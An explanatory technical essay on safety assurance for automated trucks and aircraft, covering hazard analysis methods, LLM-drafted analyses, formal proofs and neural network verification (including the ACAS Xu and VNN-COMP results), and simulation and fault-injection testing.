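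The car industry's main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when electronic systems malfunction. It does not cover the accident on the bend, where nothing malfunctions. The industry's separate standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", ISO 21448, covers hazards from inadequate specifications, the limits of sensors and algorithms, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, it covers a working camera that cannot tell a white trailer from a bright sky.

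### Which method finds more

Many early comparisons favoured STPA, but Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA carried them out. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared the methods using 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision avoidance system, using a different method for each.

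| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", but its three figures add up to 100%. The column therefore compares how many safety requirements the groups wrote down and cannot show how many they missed. By that count, STPA produced 36% more requirements than FMEA in 23% more time. The sessions lasted two hours, so the STPA groups may have run out of time. Groups used each method in only three sessions, and the students had little experience of safety analysis, so professionals might get different results.

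Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car's collision avoidance system with automatic braking. One author had already done the STPA, and another did the FMEA without looking at the STPA results. Their table lists 30 distinct hazards. Both methods found 11 of them, STPA alone found another 11, and FMEA alone found eight. (The article's text gives 13 shared hazards, apparently because two of the STPA hazards each match two from the FMEA.) An analyst using only one method would have missed at least a quarter of the hazards, though the paper concludes that the two deliver similar results. STPA described causes in more detail, especially communication errors. FMEA did about as well as STPA on software hazards, although its critics say it cannot find them.

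Because a different person applied each method, some of the differences may come from the analysts.

### How far analysts agree

Hospitals also use FMEA, and researchers there have measured how much the result depends on the team. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) describes a study by Shebl and colleagues in which two teams analysed the use of the same two antibiotics. Each team listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, and the teams did not agree on the five most serious.

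The reasoning behind defect seeding gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. Together the teams found 83 failures, and each found about a third of those on the other's list. If each also found about a third of all the failures, the total was about 150. The true total would be higher if both teams mainly found the obvious failures, and lower if they described the same failure in different ways.

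Shebl and colleagues later checked the lists against 22 incidents hospital staff had reported. Nine were of types the teams had not listed, and seven of those involved missed doses, the most common type of incident in the reports.

Scores vary as well. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy, individual scores on a ten-point scale differed by more than five points for 17 of 34 failures. The participants then settled the scores by consensus. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, experts from several institutions still could not agree on every score after discussion, and they found detectability the hardest.

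Westgard also quotes an estimate that a healthcare FMEA takes 96 person-hours, with eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. Hospitals and trucks differ, but these results fit Ebert and Weyrich's middling rating for coverage better than their positive rating for efficiency.

### Drafts by language models

Language models could save many of those hours. The 2025 review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* describes Xu's analyses of products including electric scooters and car seats, in which ChatGPT identified failures that human analysts had missed. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues report high accuracy on STPA tasks, checked against engineers' and researchers' analyses of real systems.

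Other experiments found clearer limits. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports 70–90% accuracy for FMEAs that language models drafted from diagrams. Poor diagrams made the drafts markedly worse, and the models could not reliably devise new ways to detect failures. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tried a step-by-step workflow on a manufacturing example. The workflow took less expert effort than a traditional workshop but produced a less complete analysis than experts working alone.

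In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, using 3,000 analyses that certified engineers had produced in car projects. All concerned the same malfunction, in which the car drives forward when it should not. The engineers had described each hazard and rated its severity, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could avoid harm. ISO 26262 combines these three ratings into a risk class. The lowest class, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and the others run from A to D, the strictest.

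Nine language models analysed 1,000 of the situations after seeing worked examples. All scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for the chain of events leading to the accident. The models often left out important details, such as a downhill road or the distance to the car ahead. Another language model scored the analyses, and its scores agreed closely with engineers' ratings on a sample.

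The models did badly on risk classes too. The best scored 0.261 on a measure for which 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. A few fixed rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of class A, B and C hazards that they wrongly dismissed as QM, the most dangerous kind of error, from 14.9% to 41.0%. The models also rated some hazards too high. One put a hazard in class D when the experts had chosen B, because it overlooked how much room the driver had to react.

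Software can ensure that a hazard analysis is complete more easily than it can ensure that the analysis is correct. The STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) creates an entry for each of the four ways each command can be unsafe. A language model must complete the entry or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, but these counts don't show how many an expert would accept. Tetteh and colleagues warn that such tools can cite safety standards that do not exist and write requirements too vague to test, so their tool checks for both problems.

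Language models therefore move hazard analysis partway up Ebert and Weyrich's map, because a program can write the first draft and redo it after each software update, but engineers still have to rate the risks and find what the draft leaves out. The analysis is still white-box, because the program needs a description of the design.

### The objection that nobody can list every cause

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) argue that existing risk analysis is unrealistic in surroundings as complex as a public road, because it requires engineers to analyse the causes of danger exhaustively and build in protection at the design stage. They cite a list of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles. Engineers could study these one at a time, but there are 15,400 possible pairs. They consider simulation and testing the only feasible way to assess a whole system.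 They also describe a trend towards protection during operation, in which a trusted monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted system when the main one breaks an essential rule.

The hospital studies support Sifakis and Harel's doubts about completeness. But testers still need to know what to look for, and Sifakis and Harel note that existing test methods pursue well-defined objectives. Their monitor also needs somebody to write down the essential rules. A search program has the same limitation as cognitive testing. If engineers set it to look only for collisions with the vehicle ahead, it will pass a truck that brakes too hard for the vehicle behind to stop in time.

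To prevent this, the engineers have to list the hazard, but they don't have to list all its causes. Once they have written "the truck brakes too hard for the vehicle behind to stop", a program can search thousands of simulated cut-ins for cases where this happens, including ones with causes nobody foresaw. The list can later help organise the safety case.

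## Proofs about models, code and neural networks

A program that searches thousands of simulated cut-ins can still miss the one that ends in a crash. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to try. Suppose a car cuts in ahead of the truck and then holds a steady speed. The truck is faster by *w* metres per second. It takes *T* seconds to react, then slows by *b* metres per second each second until it matches the car's speed. The gap shrinks by *wT* metres while the truck reacts and by *w*²/(2*b*) metres while it brakes, so the truck avoids a collision whenever the initial gap *g* satisfies

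*g* > *wT* + *w*²/(2*b*).

If *w* is 5, *T* is 0.8 and *b* is 5, the gap must exceed 6.5 metres. Ten thousand simulated cut-ins would cover only the cases simulated, whereas the inequality covers every gap, speed and braking rate. It does not cover a car that brakes after cutting in, because the calculation assumes that car keeps a steady speed.

### How engineers build a proof

Model checking suits systems with a limited number of states. Take the hazard on the bend, where the tracker deletes any car that the radar has not detected for half a second. Engineers can describe it in steps of a tenth of a second with three variables: whether the radar detects the car, how many steps have passed since it last did (0 to 5), and whether the brakes are on. That gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 possible states. A program then explores them:

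1. It starts from the state in which the car is close, the radar detects it and the brakes are on.
2. It lists every state that could come next. Either the radar detects the car again and the count returns to zero, or it does not and the count rises by one.
3. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear.
4. It checks every state it has found against the requirement that the brakes stay on while the car is close.

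After five steps without a detection, the program reaches a state in which the brakes are off. It prints the path that led there, so the engineers can see the cause. If it had visited every reachable state without finding such a state, it would have proved the requirement for this model. Each added on/off variable doubles the number of states, so adding twenty turns 24 states into about 25 million. Model checkers for real code therefore need ways to treat many states at once. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth competition among programs that verify software automatically.

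Theorem proving works on formulas, so it can deal with infinitely many states. The usual method is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the braking truck, the invariant is that *g* − *w*²/(2*b*) is positive. While the truck brakes, *g* and *w*²/(2*b*) both shrink at the rate *w*, so their difference stays constant. If it is positive when braking begins, it is still positive when the speeds match. At that point *w* is zero, so the gap is positive. A person or a program writes out the steps of the proof, and a small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects each one.

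Reachability analysis follows a set of possible situations through time. Suppose the gap is between 20 and 30 metres, the truck is 4 to 6 metres per second faster than the car, and it slows by 2 metres per second every second. After one second the gap must be between 15 and 27 metres, and after two between 12 and 26. By the time the truck has matched the car's speed in every case, the gap is between 11 and 26 metres. It never reaches zero, so no starting point within those ranges leads to a crash. For more complicated motion, tools usually calculate a set slightly larger than the true one. A safe result still holds, because the larger set includes every situation in the true one, but an apparent collision may be a false alarm.

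### A neural network by hand

Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Consider a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

Suppose the engineers want to prove that *y* always stays below 1.5. They can start by passing intervals through the network. As *x* runs from −1 to 1, *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the intervals puts *y* between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the bound.

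The bound is loose because *y* could reach 2 only if *h*₁ and *h*₂ were both 1, and that would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The intervals record the range of each unit but lose the fact that both depend on the same input. Splitting the problem at zero, where each ReLU switches on or off, restores some of that information:

| Case | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* from −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
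| *x* from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

In both cases *y* is at most 1, which proves the requirement. However, splitting on each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Sloping bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, *h*₁ never exceeds (*x* + 1)/2 and *h*₂ never exceeds (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1. The best current tools calculate sloping bounds for a whole network and split only where the bounds are too loose.

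### ACAS X and its safe regions

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them how to avoid it. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a successor, ACAS X, which researchers have stress-tested in simulation and studied with proofs. Its designers used a mathematical model of uncertain encounters to calculate the best advice for each situation in advance, and stored the results in a large lookup table. The main version tells pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises horizontal turns.

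It is hard to prove such a table safe entry by entry. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the table divides a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 regions, which give rise to at least half a trillion cases. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues therefore asked the simpler question of when a given piece of advice is safe, whatever method produced it.

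Suppose an intruder is flying level at the aircraft's own height and will meet it in *t* seconds. If the aircraft climbs at 25 feet per second and needs 100 feet of separation, the advice to climb is safe when *t* is at least 4. These values of *t* form a safe region. The real regions also allow for the time an aircraft takes to reach its new climb rate. Their formulas use symbols for quantities such as acceleration instead of fixed numbers, so engineers can reuse them when the table changes.

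Jeannin and colleagues modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines separate decisions, such as a new advisory, with continuous motion. They looked at it from the side, with two aircraft approaching each other in a vertical plane, and surrounded each aircraft with a zone shaped like a hockey puck that the other must not enter. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives their theorem in this form:

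(*init* ∧ *L*) → [((*advisory*; ?*L* ∪ *skip*); *acc*; *motion*)∗] *nocol*

Here *L* means the current advisory is in its safe region, so it will need no later correction, and *init* contains some simple starting conditions. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means the steps inside can repeat any number of times. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test ?*L*, or keeps the old one. The aircraft then accelerates and moves. If the flight starts safely, *nocol* holds throughout, meaning the aircraft never collide.

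The theorem shows that advisories prevent collisions if they stay inside their safe regions, but not that the real table gives only such advisories. When Jeannin and colleagues compared their regions with the version of ACAS X then under development, they found some advisories that conflicted with the theorem. Such a conflict does not make a collision certain, since a later advisory might still separate the aircraft, but it gives engineers a specific case to examine.

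The proof also took hundreds of hours of human effort, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method that automatically derives an explicit formula for the safe region from the aircraft's path.

### What Reluplex proved about the ACAS Xu networks

The lookup table for ACAS Xu takes up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, and together they take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the intruder, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation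 determine which of the 45 networks the system uses.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that searches for an input that would make a neural network violate a stated property. It first lets some ReLUs have impossible values, then corrects them one by one, and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when repeated corrections fail. It often needed to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs. If the program shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

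| Property | Checks | Proved | Violated | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant, slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
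| Six properties, each for one network | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 166 checks that finished took about ten days of computing time in total. One violation was a genuine discrepancy. When the aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network should have advised either "clear of conflict" or another weak left. Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

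Katz and colleagues also proved, for each of five input points, that no change to the input below a certain size could alter the advice. However, their program rounds numbers as ordinary computer arithmetic does, and they acknowledge that their precautions against rounding errors do not guarantee correct results.

### Collisions that the network properties missed

All these properties concern a single output of the network. A network might correctly advise a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and still advise it too late, or reverse the advice a few seconds later. To find out whether the aircraft collide, researchers must analyse the closed loop, in which the aircraft follows the network's advice and the new positions become the network's next inputs.

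Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the 45 networks under conditions that favoured them. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the network, then worked backwards:

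1. Divide all possible collisions into cells. The coarsest grid had 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under a given advisory.
3. Run the network on the grid points in that earlier region, and keep those where it gives that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier situations remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

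A chain that gets that far back is a complete flight from a normal start to a collision. Bak and Tran found such flights within a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, also produced collisions from the same starting points. In one collision, a slow aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came within range but could not avoid it. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back into danger.

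They then limited the system's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With rounding, the system was safe in all 3.7 million cases, and the proof took 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks caused a collision.

Random simulation would have struggled to find that case. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters with the aircraft at the same height, and another 100 with their heights converging. The same-height batches averaged about 17 collisions each. The converging-height batches produced only about seven collisions in all 150 million runs, and in none of these was the controlled aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second. Uniform random sampling is a weak form of black-box testing, though, so these results do not show how a directed search would have done.

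The method also uses testing as part of a proof. Bak and Tran ran the networks on every relevant grid point without looking at the weights, so their proof is dynamic and treats the networks as black boxes, although it needs an exact model of the aircraft. This is possible because rounding leaves a finite number of inputs. The safety proof therefore applies only to an aircraft that performs the rounding on board.

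### How far network verification has come

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in July 2026. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

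The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It gave one wrong answer. Nearly a third of the problems came from a single set of tiny text classifiers, all of which it solved. Without them, its share falls to 90.9%. The table gives its results on some of the sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
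| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic sign recognisers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

In 2017, Reluplex took days to check some ACAS Xu properties and could not resolve others. Three tools have since each solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

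Size alone no longer determines whether a network is too hard to verify. Corso and colleagues' rule of thumb, that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large to verify, now needs an exception for narrow properties. In the VGG16 problems, a tool must determine whether small changes to particular pixels of one picture can make the network misclassify it, and some problems involve only a single pixel. Vision transformers are far smaller, but their more complicated arithmetic is harder to bound. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. Relying on ACT's figure would be risky, because this set contains few known counterexamples that could expose a faulty verifier, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

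The traffic sign results are less encouraging for road vehicles. The winner's 80% consists entirely of counterexamples, to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any property. The tools were still useful, because they showed that slight changes to an image can make these networks misread a sign.

Verifiers can contain bugs. The organisers hide counterexamples in some networks, and NeuralSAT, one of the better tools, gave eight wrong answers on those networks alone. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as theorem provers already do.

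### Proofs written by language models

Checkable proofs have long existed for ordinary code, but people had to write most of them. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, are eight times as long as the program.

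In October 2026, Anthropic announced machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude, the company's language model, wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a formal methods firm. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that they run to 180 million lines.

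OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure, whereas a fuzz test tries only a sample of inputs. The proofs concern the compiled machine code, so a compiler error cannot invalidate them. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

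Comparing the 123 libraries with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates the gain, because the proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a narrower guarantee that programs started from 239 entry points exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, in a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment. A library could meet this guarantee and still return the wrong answer every time. Even so, nobody had produced proofs of this kind for so much existing software before, mainly because of the cost of human labour.

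Language models suit writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model has to try again, and that the checker is small enough to verify. The hazard analyses that language models draft have no such safeguard because no program can recognise a wrong severity rating.

Progress has been quick. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the formal methods company Galois found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a pipeline that translates working cryptographic code into the language of a proof checker, where AI provers complete the proofs. The makers of Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, created it with Claude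 Code in two months, and it solved 3,108 problems without a wrong answer.

This changes Ebert and Weyrich's 2019 map. Its automatic white-box corner contained only simulation, and their table of ten techniques left out formal proof. Model checkers and network verifiers already ran automatically, but theorem proving took so much expert labour that it belonged near the bottom of the map. It is now moving up as that labour shrinks. Updating the code need not undo the proofs either. Lean (2026), the project behind a popular proof checker, reports that proofs for Microsoft's cryptographic library adapt as programmers rewrite the code, and quotes a team member: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

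Black-box methods therefore no longer have as clear an advantage in automation as they did in 2019. Engineers can increasingly automate proofs about the truck's handwritten braking rule, or the code that decodes its radar messages, and repeat them after each update. However, a braking rule may lack the unusually precise specifications that cryptographic code has.

### Proving the wrong property

The 35 violations in the Reluplex results were effectively false alarms, caused by a wrong property rather than faulty networks. The developers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can have the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The opposite error, such as leaving out the vehicle behind the truck, is more dangerous because the proof can succeed while the hazard remains.

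Testing has the same weakness, but to attempt a proof, engineers must at least write the property down exactly, and a counterexample shows them where it differs from what they want. Kleppmann expects writing specifications to become the main difficulty as proofs become easier to produce, but argues that specifications are much quicker to write than proofs used to be. Taking them from existing tests, as Anthropic and Theorem did, is quicker still. That works well for software crashes, but few projects already have a test for considerate braking.

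### When the world differs from the model

A proof about the truck assumes a braking rate, and ice can make that assumption false. The ACAS X proofs depend on assumptions about how soon and how strongly the pilot responds. Engineers can often broaden such assumptions to cover more cases. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* models the encounter as a game in which the intruder's pilot decides independently, so the proof no longer assumes that the intruder is predictable. However, covering more cases usually shrinks the safe region, and if a system must stay safe against every conceivable manoeuvre, there may be no safe advice it can give.

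Another approach is to check the assumptions during operation. A monitor could measure the truck's braking rate and increase the following distance if the rate is lower than assumed, though this helps only if the monitor detects the shortfall in time.

Unrealistic assumptions weaken a counterexample less than they weaken a proof. Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors and aircraft that follow commands immediately. These assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, but they make the collisions stronger evidence against the system, since neither sensor noise nor a slow response could have caused them.

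### Cameras and other learned perception

The ACAS Xu networks receive distances and speeds, which engineers can put into a formula, but a camera network receives pixels, and no formula defines which arrangements of them show a car cutting in. Verifiers usually avoid this problem by proving that small changes to one picture do not alter the network's answer. In the vision transformer problems, for example, each colour value may change by at most 1/255 of its range. These proofs are useful against slight noise but have little bearing on fog or an unfamiliar trailer.

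The most promising reply is to attach a second network that generates the pictures. Three sets of problems in VNN-COMP 2026 use this approach, one with slanted handwritten digits and two with vehicles. In one of the vehicle sets, a generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the view. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats both as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance. The winning tool solved 20 of the 21 problems, producing eight proofs and 12 counterexamples, on networks of up to 68 million parameters.

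The other vehicle set concerns an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, and 59 of the answers were proofs. The proofs show that the controller behaves almost like a set of simpler linear rules. Engineers can use these rules in a closed-loop analysis to check whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

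These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. If its training images never included low sun on a wet road, the proof probably doesn't cover that view, and testers have to show it to the camera themselves.

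## Tests in simulation and with injected faults

To test a truck's camera in low sun on a wet road, engineers can wait for the weather or create the view in a simulator. The simulator calculates what the truck's sensors would detect, passes this to the driving software, and moves a simulated truck according to the software's commands, so the test runs as a closed loop. Engineers name each kind of test after the part of the truck they place "in the loop" with the simulated world.

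### One cut-in in four set-ups

| Set-up | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing | A model of the braking rule, the truck, the road and the other car |
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software, on an office computer | The truck, the road and the other car |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The driving software, on the truck's own computer | The truck, the road and the other car |
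| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole truck, on rollers or an empty test track | The other car and, on rollers, the road |

Suppose a car cuts in 7 metres ahead of the truck and travels 5 metres per second slower. In the model, the truck reacts in 0.8 seconds and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. By the formula for the braking truck, it needs a gap of more than 6.5 metres, so it avoids the car with half a metre to spare. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

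The engineers then run the finished software. It does not respond to the car until the car's centre crosses the lane marking, a detail missing from the model. This adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time, so the truck needs 7.5 metres and hits the car. After the engineers correct the code, they move it to the truck's own computer, which also has to process pictures from several cameras. Under that load, the truck's computer responds 0.15 seconds later than the office computer did, so the truck needs 7.25 metres and hits the car again.

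Once the engineers have lightened the load, they drive the real truck along an empty track while a simulator adds the car to the truck's sensor signals. With a full trailer, the truck decelerates at only 4 m/s². It needs 7.125 metres to stop, 12.5 centimetres more than it has, but there is no collision because the car is simulated.

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) describes a hardware-in-the-loop rig for testing driving software. A workstation runs CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and sends camera images ten times a second to an embedded computer, which returns 100 driving commands a second.

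The earlier set-ups remain useful because they are cheaper and often faster. Developers of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles, run the clock in their automated software tests at ten times normal speed. A hardware test has to run in real time because it also checks the computer's timing.

### Testing sensing, deciding and acting separately

A function test of sensing compares the objects the software detects with those the simulator placed on the road. RoboticLab's *Validation Approaches* recommends counting missed and false detections separately for each type of object and each range of distances. Errors at close range deserve the most attention because they affect braking the most. Testers can also interrupt the satellite signal and measure how far the truck's position estimate drifts and how quickly it recovers. To test deciding, they give the planner the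 exact positions of other cars and check its commands. To test acting, they send a braking command and measure how the truck slows.

The truck can pass all these tests and still drive badly. Suppose the sensing test allows an error of half a metre in the position of the car ahead. The software places the car half a metre too far away and, a tenth of a second later, half a metre too close. The car seems to have moved an extra metre towards the truck, so the planner calculates a closing speed 10 metres per second too high and brakes hard for no reason. The tests missed this because both errors were within the sensing limit and the planner was tested with exact positions.

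An end-to-end system has no separate planner to test, but engineers can run the network on stored pictures and compare its steering with a human driver's. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, call this model-level testing and compare it to the unit tests of ordinary software. The weakness of this method is that the network's errors never build up, because each stored picture shows the road from where the human driver kept the vehicle. On a real motorway, a truck travelling at 25 metres per second and pointing half a degree off course drifts about 22 centimetres sideways every second. With half a metre to spare, it leaves its lane in just over two seconds. Only a closed-loop test shows whether the network corrects the drift.

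### Choosing a fault and the moment to inject it

Fault injection stresses a system on purpose to show how it copes when a part fails, which tests of a healthy truck don't show. Besides changing the voltage on a circuit, testers can expose hardware to abnormal temperatures or feed software distorted inputs, according to *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020). *Avis* (2021) gives a reason to start with the sensors. In a study of ArduPilot and PX4, another open-source autopilot, sensor-handling bugs made up 20% of reported bugs but 40% of those that made the aircraft crash. The developers of both autopilots had unit-tested that code but had not tested it comprehensively in different environments.

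Yuan and Kurdahi's rig can inject several kinds of fault. It can delay camera pictures until the software discards them, misalign a camera, or flip single bits in the processor while it is calculating. They measured how often a system with separate perception, planning and control completed its manoeuvre as it lost more pictures:

| Manoeuvre | 1% lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
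| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Taking a sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

Losing one picture in ten made the system fail almost half the time in overtaking, but someone who tested only vehicle following might conclude that it tolerates this loss.

The moment of the fault matters too. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested driving software from NVIDIA and from Baidu, whose system is called Apollo. They defined a vehicle's safety margin as

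*δ* = *d*(safe) − *d*(stop),

where *d*(safe) is how far it can travel without hitting anything and *d*(stop) is how far it needs to stop. In one simulated motorway run, another car changed lanes in front of the vehicle and reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2. The injector then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the vehicle crashed. With a 20-metre margin, the software would have had much more time to correct the error.

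Faults injected at random rarely hit such a moment. Jha and colleagues made 2,400 random bit flips in the graphics processor running NVIDIA's software. About 1.9% silently altered the driving commands and 7.35% crashed or froze the software, but none made the vehicle leave its lane or come within a metre of an obstacle. They expected a backup system to take over after a crash or freeze. The silent errors did little harm because the software recalculates its commands many times a second, smooths out sudden changes and combines several sensors.

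To find the dangerous moments, Jha and colleagues built a statistical model of how an error spreads from one part of the software to the next, and used it to predict which faults would turn a positive safety margin negative. The model selected 561 of 98,400 possible faults in Apollo in less than four hours. Injecting these faults caused a hazard in 460 cases (82%), and nearly all the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian. Earlier, 5,000 random injections over several weeks had caused no hazards.

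Jha and colleagues report a 3,690-fold speed-up over simulating every fault on the list, which would have taken 615 days. That figure excludes the time needed to confirm the predictions. At nine minutes per simulation, running the 561 chosen faults takes another three and a half days, which reduces the speed-up to about 170-fold. This is still a great improvement, although finding out how many dangerous faults the model missed would require the 615-day run.

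The method requires knowing how the parts of the software connect, and the engineers had to change the source code to corrupt values inside it, so it is not black-box. Dropping camera images requires access only to the inputs, so testers can do it to a supplier's sealed system. Knowing the software's internal structure does help explain the results, however. Deleting obstacles from the software's representation of the road endangered Apollo more than NVIDIA's system, which has a separate network that detects free road and can compensate for a missing obstacle.

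### From the simulator to a test track

These results all come from simulated roads. To find out whether they hold on a real one, Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a detailed digital copy of a Californian test track (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). In their scenario, a car running Apollo turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. A program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. In about 2% of 1,294 simulations, the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which counted as unsafe.

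Fremont and colleagues then repeated seven of the cases on the track, with a real car and a dummy on a moving platform.

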